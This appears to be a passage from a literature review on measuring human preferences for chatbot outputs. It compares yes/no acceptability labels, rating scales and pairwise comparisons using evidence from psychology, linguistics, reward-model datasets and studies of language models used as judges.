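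Economists have argued about this problem in surveys of happiness, where people choose answers such as "not too happy" and "very happy". *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that the standard models can't determine which of two groups is happier on average unless happiness varies by exactly the same amount within each group. With only two possible answers and no assumptions about the distribution, a survey can show that one group is happier on average only if everyone in it answers "happy" and everyone in the other answers "unhappy". Likewise, acceptance rates of 95% for one output and 50% for another would not prove that the first is better on average.

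In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) trace such reversals to factors whose effects differ between happier and less happy people, and they propose a test for this. By the same logic, if everyone's impression of A were better than their impression of B by the same amount, no stretching of the scale could reverse the order. Correcting a wrong date may improve everyone's impression by nearly the same amount, but making an answer funnier probably doesn't.

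Response times can reveal more than yes/no answers alone, because people tend to answer faster when they are further from the threshold. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) tested this in an online survey of about 8,000 people. After an answer such as "rather happy", they asked whether the person was "very happy" or "moderately happy". In all 28 comparisons, people who chose the stronger follow-up answer had, on average, answered the original question faster, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level. Since some people read and click faster than others, Liu and Netzer adjusted each person's times for how long that person took to state their marital status.

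Response times can replace assumptions about the noise in people's choices. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if, for every time limit, at least as many people choose A within the limit as choose B. A minority who intensely dislike A would violate this condition, because they would choose B very quickly. Benkert and colleagues extend the approach to yes/no responses in general and suggest using it to detect polarized political attitudes, since a divided population should answer faster than a wavering one.

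Response times don't always show which of two groups has the higher average. In the two-answer version of their survey, Liu and Netzer could use response times to rank the averages of every pair of groups they compared on attitudes to risk and on satisfaction with work and social life. On questions about patience, they often could not rank the groups with confidence. For chatbot outputs, the time before a click also depends on the text's length and the reader's speed, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare response times only within similar conditions, for example between judgments by one annotator.

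### Choice frequency as cardinal utility

Despite these problems, psychologists and economists have long used choice frequencies to measure how far apart two options are. Gustav Fechner laid the foundations in his 1860 work on perception, and Thurstone developed the idea for comparisons. Strong evidence supports this approach. People pick the brighter of two lights more reliably when the difference in brightness is larger, and their choices based on taste follow similar patterns. In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people bets and assumed that someone who took a bet about half the time valued it the same as passing. They used these bets to estimate how much each person valued different sums of money. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe how, in the remaining decisions, people chose the option with the higher estimated utility more often as the difference in utility grew.

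Gérard Debreu proved in 1958 that choice frequencies can support a cardinal utility scale, meaning one on which the sizes of differences matter. On this scale, A beats B more often than C beats D exactly when the difference in utility between A and B is larger. No particular noise curve is necessary. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, sets out the two conditions that Debreu used:

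- The quadruple condition: A beats B at least as often as C beats D if and only if A beats C at least as often as B beats D.
- Solvability: if A beats B 80% of the time and C 60% of the time, then for every frequency in between, such as 70%, there is some option that A beats exactly that often.

The quadruple condition can fail when choice frequencies have a ceiling. In Ryan's example, the frequency of choosing the better option rises with the difference in utility but stops at 75%. If A, B and C have utilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.25, A beats B 55% of the time, so Debreu's scale must give A a higher utility than B. But A and B both beat C exactly 75% of the time, so the scale must also give them the same utility, which is impossible. Some versions of the theory therefore exclude pairs in which one option always wins. The distance between two very different outputs then has to be found by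 adding up smaller steps through outputs of intermediate quality.

Debreu's conditions concern pairs of outputs, so this theory doesn't apply directly to acceptability labels. With only one acceptance rate per output, we have no comparisons to check for consistency.

People rarely choose an option that is obviously worse in some respect and better in none, which Ryan calls a major limitation of theories in Fechner's tradition. The text with the spelling mistake is such an option, so choice frequencies exaggerate how much worse it is.

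### Frequency and importance

In Whitfill and Slocum's example, choice frequencies make correcting a spelling mistake look as important as correcting dangerous medical advice. Acceptability labels distinguish the two errors better in this example, because a spelling mistake rarely makes a text unacceptable. Suppose people accept the correct version of each text 97% of the time, the version with the spelling mistake 93% of the time, and the dangerous advice 2% of the time. The gap in log-odds between the correct and incorrect versions is then 0.9 for the spelling mistake and 7.4 for the medical error.

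The advantage disappears when both flaws are bad enough to make people reject the output. If a birthday poem arrives in the wrong language, people may also accept it only 2% of the time. Its gap to a good poem is then 7.4, the same as the gap for medical advice that could kill someone. If most raters don't know the safe dose of a drug, 90% of them might accept the dangerous answer, which would reduce the medical gap to 1.3. The gap depends on how easily people notice a flaw and whether they think it's bad enough to reject the output, neither of which measures how much harm the flaw does.

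Whitfill and Slocum prove a more general point about trade-offs between prompts, using two language models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question and the second writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on which answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about medicine and wants the first model, while the other cares more about poems and wants the second. They would make the same choice in every comparison of two outputs. A training method that learns from only these choices must therefore select the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for at least one of them, no matter how many comparisons it uses.

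The theorem assumes that comparisons record only which output is better, not how often or how strongly people prefer it. It also requires a method that works for every set of preferences meeting four standard conditions from decision theory, which together imply that a model's value is a sum over prompts. Because of this requirement, the theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't show that training on comparisons usually picks the wrong model. A developer willing to assume that medical questions matter more can avoid the problem.

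Acceptability labels seem to offer a way out because they add a reference point, the acceptance threshold, that all prompts share. But the proof carries over. Set the threshold at zero and give the outputs these values:

| | Better medical answer | Worse medical answer | Better poem | Worse poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | +1 | −9 | +1 | −1 |
| Second developer | +1 | −1 | +1 | −9 |

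Both developers label the better outputs good and the worse ones bad, so their labels are identical too. For the first developer, the model with the better medical answer has a total value of 0 and the other model has −8. These totals are reversed for the second developer.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that the choice between models depends only on differences between outputs for the same prompt, measured in a unit common to all prompts. The reference point doesn't help with this choice because it gives prompts a shared zero but no common unit. It is useful for other decisions, such as whether a chatbot should give its best answer or hand the question to a human. Labels would be enough if the developer only wanted as many acceptable outputs as possible and didn't care how bad the others were.

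If the labels are noisy, their frequencies provide a common unit, which is the amount of noise in people's judgments. Frequencies of comparisons also provide one. But equal distances in this unit can differ enormously in importance, as the medical answer and the poem in the wrong language show. Knowing who gave each label, or asking the same people again, would make the frequencies more accurate without changing what they measure.

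Several thresholds can solve the problem if we know how far apart they are in units that people care about. A developer could show someone two outputs and ask whether they would pay one dollar to get the better one, then ask other people about five dollars or twenty. Benkert and colleagues' framework covers this case, where the price is the threshold and the amount a person is willing to pay is the hidden quantity. With enough prices, the developer can work out the whole distribution of that amount from yes/no answers, but those answers are about paying for the better output rather than whether an output is acceptable.

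## Experiments on yes/no judgments, ratings and rankings in psychology and linguistics

Linguists compared yes/no judgments with ratings and rankings before today's chatbots existed. Much of their evidence about grammar comes from asking native speakers whether a sentence sounds acceptable, so they needed to know whether a yes/no question loses information that a finer scale would capture. Their experiments test whether the share of people who accept a sentence shows how good people find it.

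The finer scales include ratings with four to seven steps and magnitude estimation, which psychologists first used to measure sensations such as loudness and brightness. In magnitude estimation, a person gives a reference sentence a number, such as 25, and then gives 50 to a sentence that seems twice as acceptable.

### Acceptance rates and average ratings

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, needed sentences that ranged from flawless to garbled, so they used Google Translate to turn English sentences from the British National Corpus into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back. One original ends "their firepower was deadly". This became "their firepower was mortal" via Spanish and "firepower they were fatal" via Japanese. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the three versions 3.69, 3.00 and 1.18 on average.

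Crowd workers judged how natural the sentences sounded by choosing between "natural" and "unnatural", choosing among four categories, or moving a slider. The first two methods covered all 2,500 sentences, and the slider covered 250 of them. After Lau and colleagues excluded careless workers, each sentence had about 14 yes/no judgments and about 10 from each other method used on it. The share of people who answered "natural" had a correlation of 0.92 with the average four-category rating and 0.93 with the average slider position. The four-category and slider averages had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, only slightly higher than either had with the yes/no shares.

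High correlations are easier to get when the sentences range from perfect to barely English. But Lau and colleagues also tested 100 examples from a syntax textbook and calculated the correlations separately for the sentences the textbook calls good and those it calls bad. The share of yes answers and the four-category ratings had a correlation of 0.91 among the good sentences and 0.83 among the bad ones, so pooled yes/no answers also reflected differences within each group.

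In *Toward a model of grammaticality judgments*, Bader and Häussler (2009) had the same people judge German sentences by magnitude estimation and by quick yes/no answers. The two kinds of judgment were highly correlated, and yes/no answers without time pressure gave similar results. Bader and Häussler explain the correlation with a model from signal detection theory that converts each sentence's graded score into a yes or a no.

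The second study, *From graded ratings to binary decisions* (Bader and Häussler, 2011), tested 120 verbs in six constructions, with 36 people for each method. The constructions had average acceptance rates between 76% and 94%, and magnitude estimation ranked them in the same order except for two swapped pairs of neighbors. The two methods agreed much less on the 720 combinations of verb and construction, where Kendall's τ was 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means that they put about 71% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Within single constructions, τ ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, which corresponds to about 60% to 78% of pairs in the same order.

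Chance probably explains much of this disagreement. Each combination had only 12 yes/no judgments, so if its true acceptance rate is 90%, the measured rate is typically off by about 9 percentage points. An error of that size matters little when one sentence is fluent and the other is garbled, but it can easily reverse the order of two sentences that most people accept. A good chatbot's answers to the same prompt are probably more like the German sentences than the garbled translations.

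Dillon and Wagers (2019), in *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory*, summarize such comparisons by saying that if one type of sentence comes out more acceptable than another with one method, it generally will with other methods too. This agreement concerns order, and high correlations establish little more about the size of the gaps. If ten sentences have acceptance rates of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, those rates correlate at 0.99 with their log-odds. Yet the step from 85% to 95% is three times as large as the step from 45% to 55% in log-odds, and the same size in percentage points. A correlation of 0.92 with average ratings therefore can't show whether percentage points or log-odds better match the differences people feel.

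### Small differences

In *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, Weskott and Fanselow compared two German word orders that are both grammatical. German speakers usually put the subject first, but they can also put an object before it, as in "that the sheik the president has received", where the German articles show that the president received the sheik. People find the object-first order less acceptable when no context justifies it. The effect is usually weaker for indirect objects than for direct ones.

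Two groups of 48 students gave yes/no judgments of the same sentences. In another session two weeks before or after, one group also rated the sentences from 1 to 7, and the other used magnitude estimation. The order of the sessions made no difference. The table shows the average for the usual word order, then for the object-first order. The last column is the drop for direct objects divided by the drop for indirect objects, using log-odds for the yes/no judgments.

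| Method | Direct objects | Indirect objects | Ratio of the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, first group | 94% → 54% | 93% → 62% | 1.24 |
| Ratings from 1 to 7, first group | 6.33 → 4.14 | 6.25 → 4.33 | 1.14 |
| Yes/no, second group | 83% → 41% | 80% → 52% | 1.49 |
| Magnitude estimation (logarithms), second group | 1.35 → 0.51 | 1.25 → 0.64 | 1.38 |

The drop is larger for direct objects with every method. The ratio between the two drops differs across methods, but each average comes from only 192 judgments, so chance alone could produce these differences. Yes/no judgments may measure the relative sizes of the two drops correctly, but the results are too imprecise to confirm it.

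Weskott and Fanselow compared the methods by the share of variation in the sentences' average scores that word order explained. For direct objects, it explained 95% to 98% with every method. For indirect objects, it explained 92% with ratings, 96% with magnitude estimation, and 91% and 83% in the two yes/no groups. They suspect that random variation affects yes/no judgments more when the contrast is subtle. Even so, they conclude that the three methods are about equally informative.

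Side-by-side comparisons detect small differences better than separate ratings do. In *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018) tested 150 pairs of sentences that illustrate claims in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Linguists had judged one sentence in each pair acceptable and the other not. About 135 people took part in each half of the experiment, which gave roughly 36 judgments per pair for each method. When people saw both sentences together and chose the better one, only 11 pairs showed no statistically significant difference. The number was 24 when they rated each sentence separately on a five-point scale, and 35 with magnitude estimation, even after a correction for how each person used numbers.

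*Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments* (Sprouse and Almeida, 2017) compares four methods, including yes/no judgments, which Langsford and colleagues did not test. It estimates each method's power, or chance of detecting a real difference, using 50 differences of various sizes and samples of 5 to 100 people. Langsford and colleagues cite it as evidence that choices between matched sentences have high power, and describe their own result as a replication.

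The spelling mistake from the previous section, which lowers acceptance from 97% to 93%, shows why labels require so many more people than comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, people choose the correct version in 71% of comparisons, so an experiment with about 43 comparisons would have an 80% chance of finding a significant preference. With labels, about 440 people would have to judge both versions for the same chance, because a rater gives the two versions different labels only about 10% of the time, and identical labels don't show which version is better.

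### Near the ends of the scale

In the experiment with translated sentences, the yes/no averages piled up at the top of the scale much more than the averages from the finer scales. The small number of judgments per sentence, about 14, can explain this. A sentence that 95% of people accept has a 49% chance of getting 14 yeses in a row, and one that 99% accept has an 87% chance. If both do, both have an observed acceptance rate of 100% and infinite log-odds. The four-category scale avoids some of this because people can choose between "somewhat natural" and "extremely natural", which in effect adds a stricter threshold.

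For the two groups of German students, the choice of unit changes which group shows the larger effect. For direct objects, acceptance fell by 40 percentage points in the first group and 42 in the second. In log-odds, it fell by 2.59 in the first group and 1.95 in the second, which makes the effect look a third larger in the first. The two units disagree mainly because the first group started closer to 100%, at 94% rather than 83%. The difference between 2.59 and 1.95 could be due to chance, so we can't conclude that the groups differed in how strongly they preferred the usual order.

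Magnitude estimation has no upper limit, so in principle it should solve the problem, but people don't seem to use numbers as the method requires. Weskott and Fanselow describe an experiment by Wolfgang Ellermeier and Günther Faulhammer in which people made a tone twice as loud as a given one, then made another three times as loud as that. The final tone should have been six times as loud as the original, but on average it was quieter than the tone people produced when asked for one five times as loud as the original. If "twice" and "three times" don't multiply to "six times" for loudness, they probably don't for acceptability either.

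The freedom to use any number also adds noise. In another experiment, Weskott and Fanselow had 24 students judge German sentences with three different word orders. When they analyzed each student's averages, word order explained 79% of the variation in ratings from 1 to 7 but only 54% of the variation in magnitude estimates. Both methods ranked the three orders the same way but differed somewhat on the distances between them. In the ratings, the step from the best order to the middle one was 2.5 times the step from the middle one to the worst. In the logarithms of the magnitude estimates, it was 3.9 times. The second step was small and therefore uncertain, so this difference too could be chance.

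### A scale from choices

Thurstone's theory of comparison led to a method for measuring how far apart items are without asking anyone for a number. People choose between pairs of items, and the researcher places all the items on a line so that the distances between them fit the choices as closely as possible. Suppose A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. If the noise in people's judgments is normal and has the same spread for every pair, A is 1 unit above B, and B is half a unit above C. A is therefore 1.5 units above C and should beat it about 93% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

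Langsford and colleagues used this method on all 300 of their sentences. They drew pairs at random, and people chose the more acceptable sentence or said the two were equally acceptable. The scale they compared with ratings came from about 5,000 judgments by 127 people, enough to cover at most one in nine of the 44,850 possible pairs. A separate group rated each sentence on the five-point scale. Langsford and colleagues standardized each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the spread of their ratings.

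The Thurstone scale and the average ratings correlated at 0.95, about as high as the correlation between two runs of either method with different people. Since the Thurstone method doesn't assume that the steps of the rating scale are equal, Langsford and colleagues conclude that the five-point scale distorts the distances very little. This is evidence about intensity as well as order, and it goes against Stevens's suspicion that such scales are only ordinal. However, moderate stretching near the ends could have gone unnoticed, because it would barely lower the correlation, as in the example with ten sentences.

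This agreement may not hold in other fields. Langsford and colleagues note that ratings and Thurstone scales have sometimes disagreed in other areas of psychology. They also drew their sentence pairs at random, so the two sentences in a pair differed in many ways at once. The experiment therefore doesn't test cases like the spelling mistake, where people's choices exaggerate a small difference.

The experiment also did not link choices to yes/no labels. We can only relate the two by combining its result with that of Lau and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.92 between acceptance rates and average ratings. If both correlations held for the same sentences, acceptance rates and the Thurstone scale would have a correlation of at least 0.75. The true correlation could be much higher, but the two studies used different sentences and rating scales.

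The Thurstone model also gave more stable results than counting wins. Langsford and colleagues calculated how often each sentence won its random comparisons, then repeated the experiment with new people and newly drawn pairs. The win rates changed noticeably more than the Thurstone scores from the same choices, because a mediocre sentence wins more often if it happens to face bad ones. Reward models have a similar problem when they learn from comparisons split into separate good and bad labels.

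The model's main assumption is that preferences are transitive, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. Langsford and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s that found violations of this in judgments of sentences. Scores on a single scale can't represent such violations, so any reward model that gives each output one score would have the same problem.

### Biases of ratings and of comparisons

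People use rating scales differently. Some give a 5 to every correct sentence and others only to elegant ones, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. Langsford and colleagues measured the effect by comparing how stable scores were when the same people repeated the test and when new people took it. Magnitude estimation scores were clearly less stable with new people. Converting each person's numbers into personal units removed much of this difference, which suggests that much of it came from how people used numbers rather than from what they thought of the sentences.

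The same correction is harder to make for acceptability labels, because they show only how often someone says yes. Someone who often says yes may be lenient or may have seen better outputs. The two groups of German students came from the same university and judged the same sentences, but the second group was stricter. It accepted the usual word order with direct objects 83% of the time, compared with 94% for the first group.

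A person's standard can also drift during a session, for example if a run of bad sentences makes the next one seem better. Researchers usually show the items to each person in a different random order so that such effects average out, though they can still affect individual judgments. According to Weskott and Fanselow, Jon Sprouse found that changing the reference sentence in magnitude estimation affects the scores of some types of sentences more than others, so it does more than change the unit of measurement.

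Comparisons avoid differences in how people use a scale, but they can make people notice things they would otherwise ignore. One pair that Langsford and colleagues tested was "There are leaves burnt" and "There are leaves green". When people saw the two sentences together, they preferred the second, contrary to what linguists had predicted. When people judged the sentences separately, the first did better. Langsford and colleagues suggest that the sentences were so similar that people noticed only the words "burnt" and "green", and chose "green" because it goes naturally with leaves. The direct comparisons contradicted the linguists on 14 of the 150 pairs, while no other method did so on more than two.

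Langsford and colleagues think that most of these 14 preferences were probably real but tiny, and that other methods were not sensitive enough to detect them. Direct comparison was also the only method that sometimes gave a significant preference for one sentence in a small sample and for the other sentence in a repeat. If a comparison has no option for a tie, people must pick a winner even when they feel no difference. They may choose at random, which only adds noise, or by an irrelevant feature such as length or position, which can look like a preference.

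Comparisons also lack a common zero point across pairs. When Lau and colleagues tested the textbook examples, many of the "good" sentences got lower ratings than some of the "bad" ones, even though people in an earlier experiment had preferred each good sentence to its bad counterpart. Labeling the preferred item in each pair "good" and the other "bad" therefore doesn't apply the same standard to every pair.

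| | Ratings of single items | Choices between items |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences between matched sentences | Harder to detect | Easier to detect |
| Differences in personal standards | Need correction | Cancel within each comparison |
| Distances across many items | Available directly | Need many linked comparisons and a model |
| Typical errors | Bunching near the ends, personal use of the scale | Attention to irrelevant contrasts, forced winners |

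### Many raters for each sentence

The experiments on sentences average answers from many people, so it matters whether yes/no answers vary because individuals waver or because they firmly disagree with each other. To see whether individuals feel degrees of acceptability, Lau and colleagues looked at single slider ratings. For comparison, they had people use the same kind of slider to judge whether numbers were odd or even and how thin or fat the people in 50 pictures were.

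People rarely chose the middle of the slider for numbers, but they often did for body weight and for sentences. So they probably didn't choose the middle for sentences only because the slider offered it. Individuals seem to feel degrees of acceptability, as the noisy-threshold model assumes. But the experiment doesn't show how often the same person would change a yes to a no, which determines whether one person's labels carry information about those degrees.

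People may also disagree more about chatbot outputs than about grammar, because judgments of a chatbot's advice or jokes depend far more on meaning and taste. Speakers of the same language largely share its grammar, but Lau and colleagues found much less agreement when they asked five linguistically trained native speakers whether 219 textbook sentences were odd in their meaning or use. Fleiss' kappa was just 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averages can still be stable when people disagree this much, but they need more raters and depend more on who those raters are.

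Langsford and colleagues found that reliability came close to its maximum at about 13 judgments per sentence. A chatbot output typically gets at most one thumbs up or down, from the user who saw it. In the experiment of Lau and colleagues, averages of 14 yes/no labels per sentence had a correlation of 0.92 with the average ratings. We roughly estimate that one label per sentence would have lowered the correlation to about 0.64, assuming that raters' errors are independent and that the yes/no averages were as reliable as the four-category averages.

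An acceptability classifier compensates by pooling labels from similar outputs. This averages out the noise, but it also averages out any difference in quality the classifier fails to detect, even one every reader would notice.

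## Experiments that collect ratings and comparisons of the same AI responses

Ratings and comparisons place linguists' test sentences similarly on a scale, but they may differ more for chatbot outputs, where people have to weigh accuracy, detail and tone against each other. Several research groups have tested this by collecting both kinds of judgment for the same outputs. When people judged one output at a time, they mostly used rating scales with at least five points, which give more information than a yes/no label.

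### Ties and reversals

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports an early experiment on outputs from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators either rated one output at a time from 1 to 7 or compared two outputs for the same prompt, choosing the better one or "equal". For 500 pairs, thirteen crowd workers rated the outputs and thirteen others made the comparisons, with four people for each judgment. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, judged 42,000 pairs in both ways.

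The ratings also imply a verdict on each pair: 5 against 4 is a win, and 5 against 5 is a tie. These verdicts differed from the direct comparisons for 59.4% of the pairs that people judged and 58% of the pairs that GPT-3.5 judged. (Those are the figures in the detailed tables. The paper's introduction swaps them.) Both figures count a tie against a win as a disagreement. The tables let us separate such cases from true reversals, and we can also calculate what would happen if the two verdicts were unrelated but had the same numbers of wins and ties:

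| | People | People, if unrelated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 33.0% | 42.0% | 38.3% |
| Tie in only one protocol | 45.0% | 46.5% | 49.1% | 50.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 11.3% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from ties. When neither protocol produced a tie, the two matched on which response was better 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5, only a little above the 50% expected by chance.

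Two people who make the same comparison also often disagree. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, people's ratings and comparisons agree about 63% of the time, so changing the protocol produced no more disagreement than changing the person. The protocols may still cause some of the disagreement, because the ratings and comparisons each combined three people's answers, which should have removed some noise and raised the agreement.

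Ties also inflate disagreement in newer data. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people who compared the same AI-generated research ideas gave identical verdicts only 44% of the time, but they contradicted each other only 10% of the time.

The disagreement between GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons can't come from using different people, but some of it comes from how Bansal and colleagues recorded ties. The model had no option to call a tie, so they recorded one whenever its choice changed with the order of the two outputs, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons still disagreed half the time.

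A third protocol in the same study showed annotators both outputs and asked them to rate each from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different verdict than separate ratings did, though the two should have matched if only the form of the answer mattered. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people attend to different qualities when they see two outputs together. Some of the 58% is presumably noise, but they don't report how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first.

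### Different qualities under each protocol

Disagreements between ratings and comparisons were more common when the ratings were close. Among pairs with different ratings, the average gap was 1.58 points when people comparing the outputs chose the higher-rated one, 1.28 when they chose the lower-rated one and 1.29 when they called a tie. For GPT-3.5, the corresponding averages were 1.22, 1.12 and 1.12. Even a gap of more than a point didn't guarantee that people comparing the outputs would agree on which was better, let alone by how much.

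To find out why, Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain their judgments of 50 pairs. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither output contained a blank. Raters gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, citing the second's many violations of the instructions. Most annotators who compared the two preferred the second, and one called the first "kind of boring in comparison". In another pair, raters found both outputs good and gave them a 6 and a 7. Annotators who compared them looked for small differences and mostly chose the one rated 6.

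These examples show that people's reasons can change depending on whether they rate or compare responses, but the examples don't establish which qualities people favor in each case. The paper's abstract describes the opposite of the "peeling" example, with raters rewarding dense answers and people who compare outputs preferring accurate ones.

Psychologists have known of similar reversals since the 1970s. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher number. One explanation is that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. If so, a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, while someone asked to rate a routine greeting may have none, and their answers look the same in the data. This also affects single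 judgments. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Whether people rate or compare outputs can also change how large an improvement looks. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca outputs. People judged the chosen outputs against those of an older OpenAI model on 553 new prompts. When people compared outputs directly, the reward model trained on ratings raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 percentage points, and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2. When people rated outputs separately, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. The model trained on comparisons therefore lost its large advantage, although the last two gains are too close to show that the model trained on ratings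 was better.

The order did reverse with GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different type of reward model. Separate ratings favored the system trained on ratings, 47.7% to 42.0%, while comparisons favored the other system, 47.3% to 43.9%. GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each reward model may have learned how GPT-3.5 tends to judge under one protocol.

### Ratings and stated strength from the same people

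*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset in which ratings and comparisons agree much better. Each annotator rated two outputs to the same prompt on five-step scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said whether one was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. Annotators could reject both outputs as invalid, but they couldn't call a tie. Most pairs had three to five annotators. To get an overall preference, the researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result, so an overall result of "no preference" usually means that annotators disagreed.

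The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the overall preference, which was scored from −3 to 3. Of the strong preferences, 93.4% were in pairs whose ratings differed by three or four points. Slight preferences were spread over a wider variety of rating differences, with 58.0% in pairs that differed by one point.

When two outputs had the same helpfulness rating, annotators preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases. The published shares imply that pairs with equal ratings but an overall preference made up about 12% of the dataset. In another 7.4% of the dataset, the ratings differed but annotators had no overall preference. About 20% of pairs were therefore tied on one measure but not the other, compared with 45% for the people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

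Part of the improvement probably comes from the design. The same people rated and compared the outputs in one sitting, so they could make their preference fit the ratings they had just written down. They also saw both outputs before rating either, so their ratings resemble Bansal and colleagues' third protocol more than they resemble separate ratings. They are even less like a thumbs up from a user who has seen only one output.

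The researchers also improved the result by dropping the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar answers were far apart. Selecting similar answers and dropping these pairs raised agreement between annotators' preferences from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843, on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more. The correlation of 0.90 describes the consensus left after this cleaning, so a single annotator's ratings would predict another's preferences less well.

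The effect of the protocol is easier to isolate when the same experts rate and compare the same items as separate tasks. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did this with five experts and a set of images. The experts agreed with each other more in comparisons than in ratings on all four measures, and the difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Ratings were still useful because images that the experts rated similarly could set the overall level of the scale.

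Higher agreement doesn't always mean that comparisons are closer to the truth. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) looked at pairs of texts that a language model's direct scores and Bradley-Terry scores from human comparisons ranked in opposite orders. Four new annotators judged these pairs without knowing either ranking. Apart from ties, they sided with the direct scores in all but one case.

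### Language models as judges

Most recent studies use language models as judges, since one model can both rate and compare thousands of outputs. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), models scored outputs from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. For four of these judges, the scores and comparisons conflicted in 23% to 37% of pairs, again counting pairs that were tied under only one method. The conflicts fell to between 15% and 29% when the researchers used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Coarse scales therefore explain some of the disagreement, but the rest persists even with a nearly continuous score.

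Ratings and comparisons conflict much more often when the outputs are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and from one capable model in the hard version. Across 13 judges, the answer that scored higher on its own also won the direct comparison in 46% to 78% of easy pairs, but in only 20% to 42% of hard ones. Random choices would agree 50% of the time if there were no ties, so such low rates suggest that the judges often gave equal scores or declared ties.

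The hard version is closer to what a reward model does in training or best-of-N selection, where all the outputs to a prompt come from the same model. People struggled with it too. When Feng and colleagues showed the same pair to two people in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. To test this, they had each model write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair of answers. Conflicts between verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped fell by 16.1%, and violations of a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. So shifting criteria explain a modest part of the inconsistency.

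A single forced choice can also make a tiny difference look decisive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave pairs of outputs scores that differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When asked to compare the outputs, the same models still picked winners, but often picked a different one when asked again. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such unstable pairs often matter least for ranking chatbots, because their outputs are the most closely matched. They matter more to a developer who wants to know how strong each preference is.

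Comparisons can also amplify the influence of features that should not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of outputs to questions from MT-Bench, a standard chatbot test. They then rewrote the lower-ranked output to be more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts, and had the models judge the pair again. On average, the verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the models compared the outputs directly, but only 9% when they scored each output separately from 1 to 7.

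Scores could be stable only because they're insensitive. To check, Tripathi and colleagues created outputs that did or did not follow formatting instructions, which a program could verify. When two outputs followed the instructions equally well, judges who scored them separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges who compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, though ties were allowed. When one output followed the instructions better, both methods usually identified it, so the scores did respond to real differences. After the researchers rewrote the worse output to be more assertive, accuracy fell sharply in comparisons but stayed about the same with separate scores.

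The result for MT-Bench is harder to interpret because a reader may reasonably prefer a clearer, more confident answer. In addition, all the judges in this experiment were language models. The human experiments on grammar found a similar effect, in which seeing two sentences together drew attention to an irrelevant word, but they don't show whether people are four times as easy to distract in comparisons as in ratings.

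### Limits on converting scores into preference strength

Suppose two prompts each have one output that people accept 95% of the time and another that they accept 80% of the time. The worse output has a wrong date on the first prompt and is a little dull on the second. If people choose the better output in 90% of comparisons on the first prompt and 65% on the second, no formula that uses only the acceptance rates can be right about both, because it would predict the same number for each pair, whatever noise curve it assumed. The Bradley-Terry formula, for example, predicts 82.6%, which is too low for the first prompt and too high for the second.

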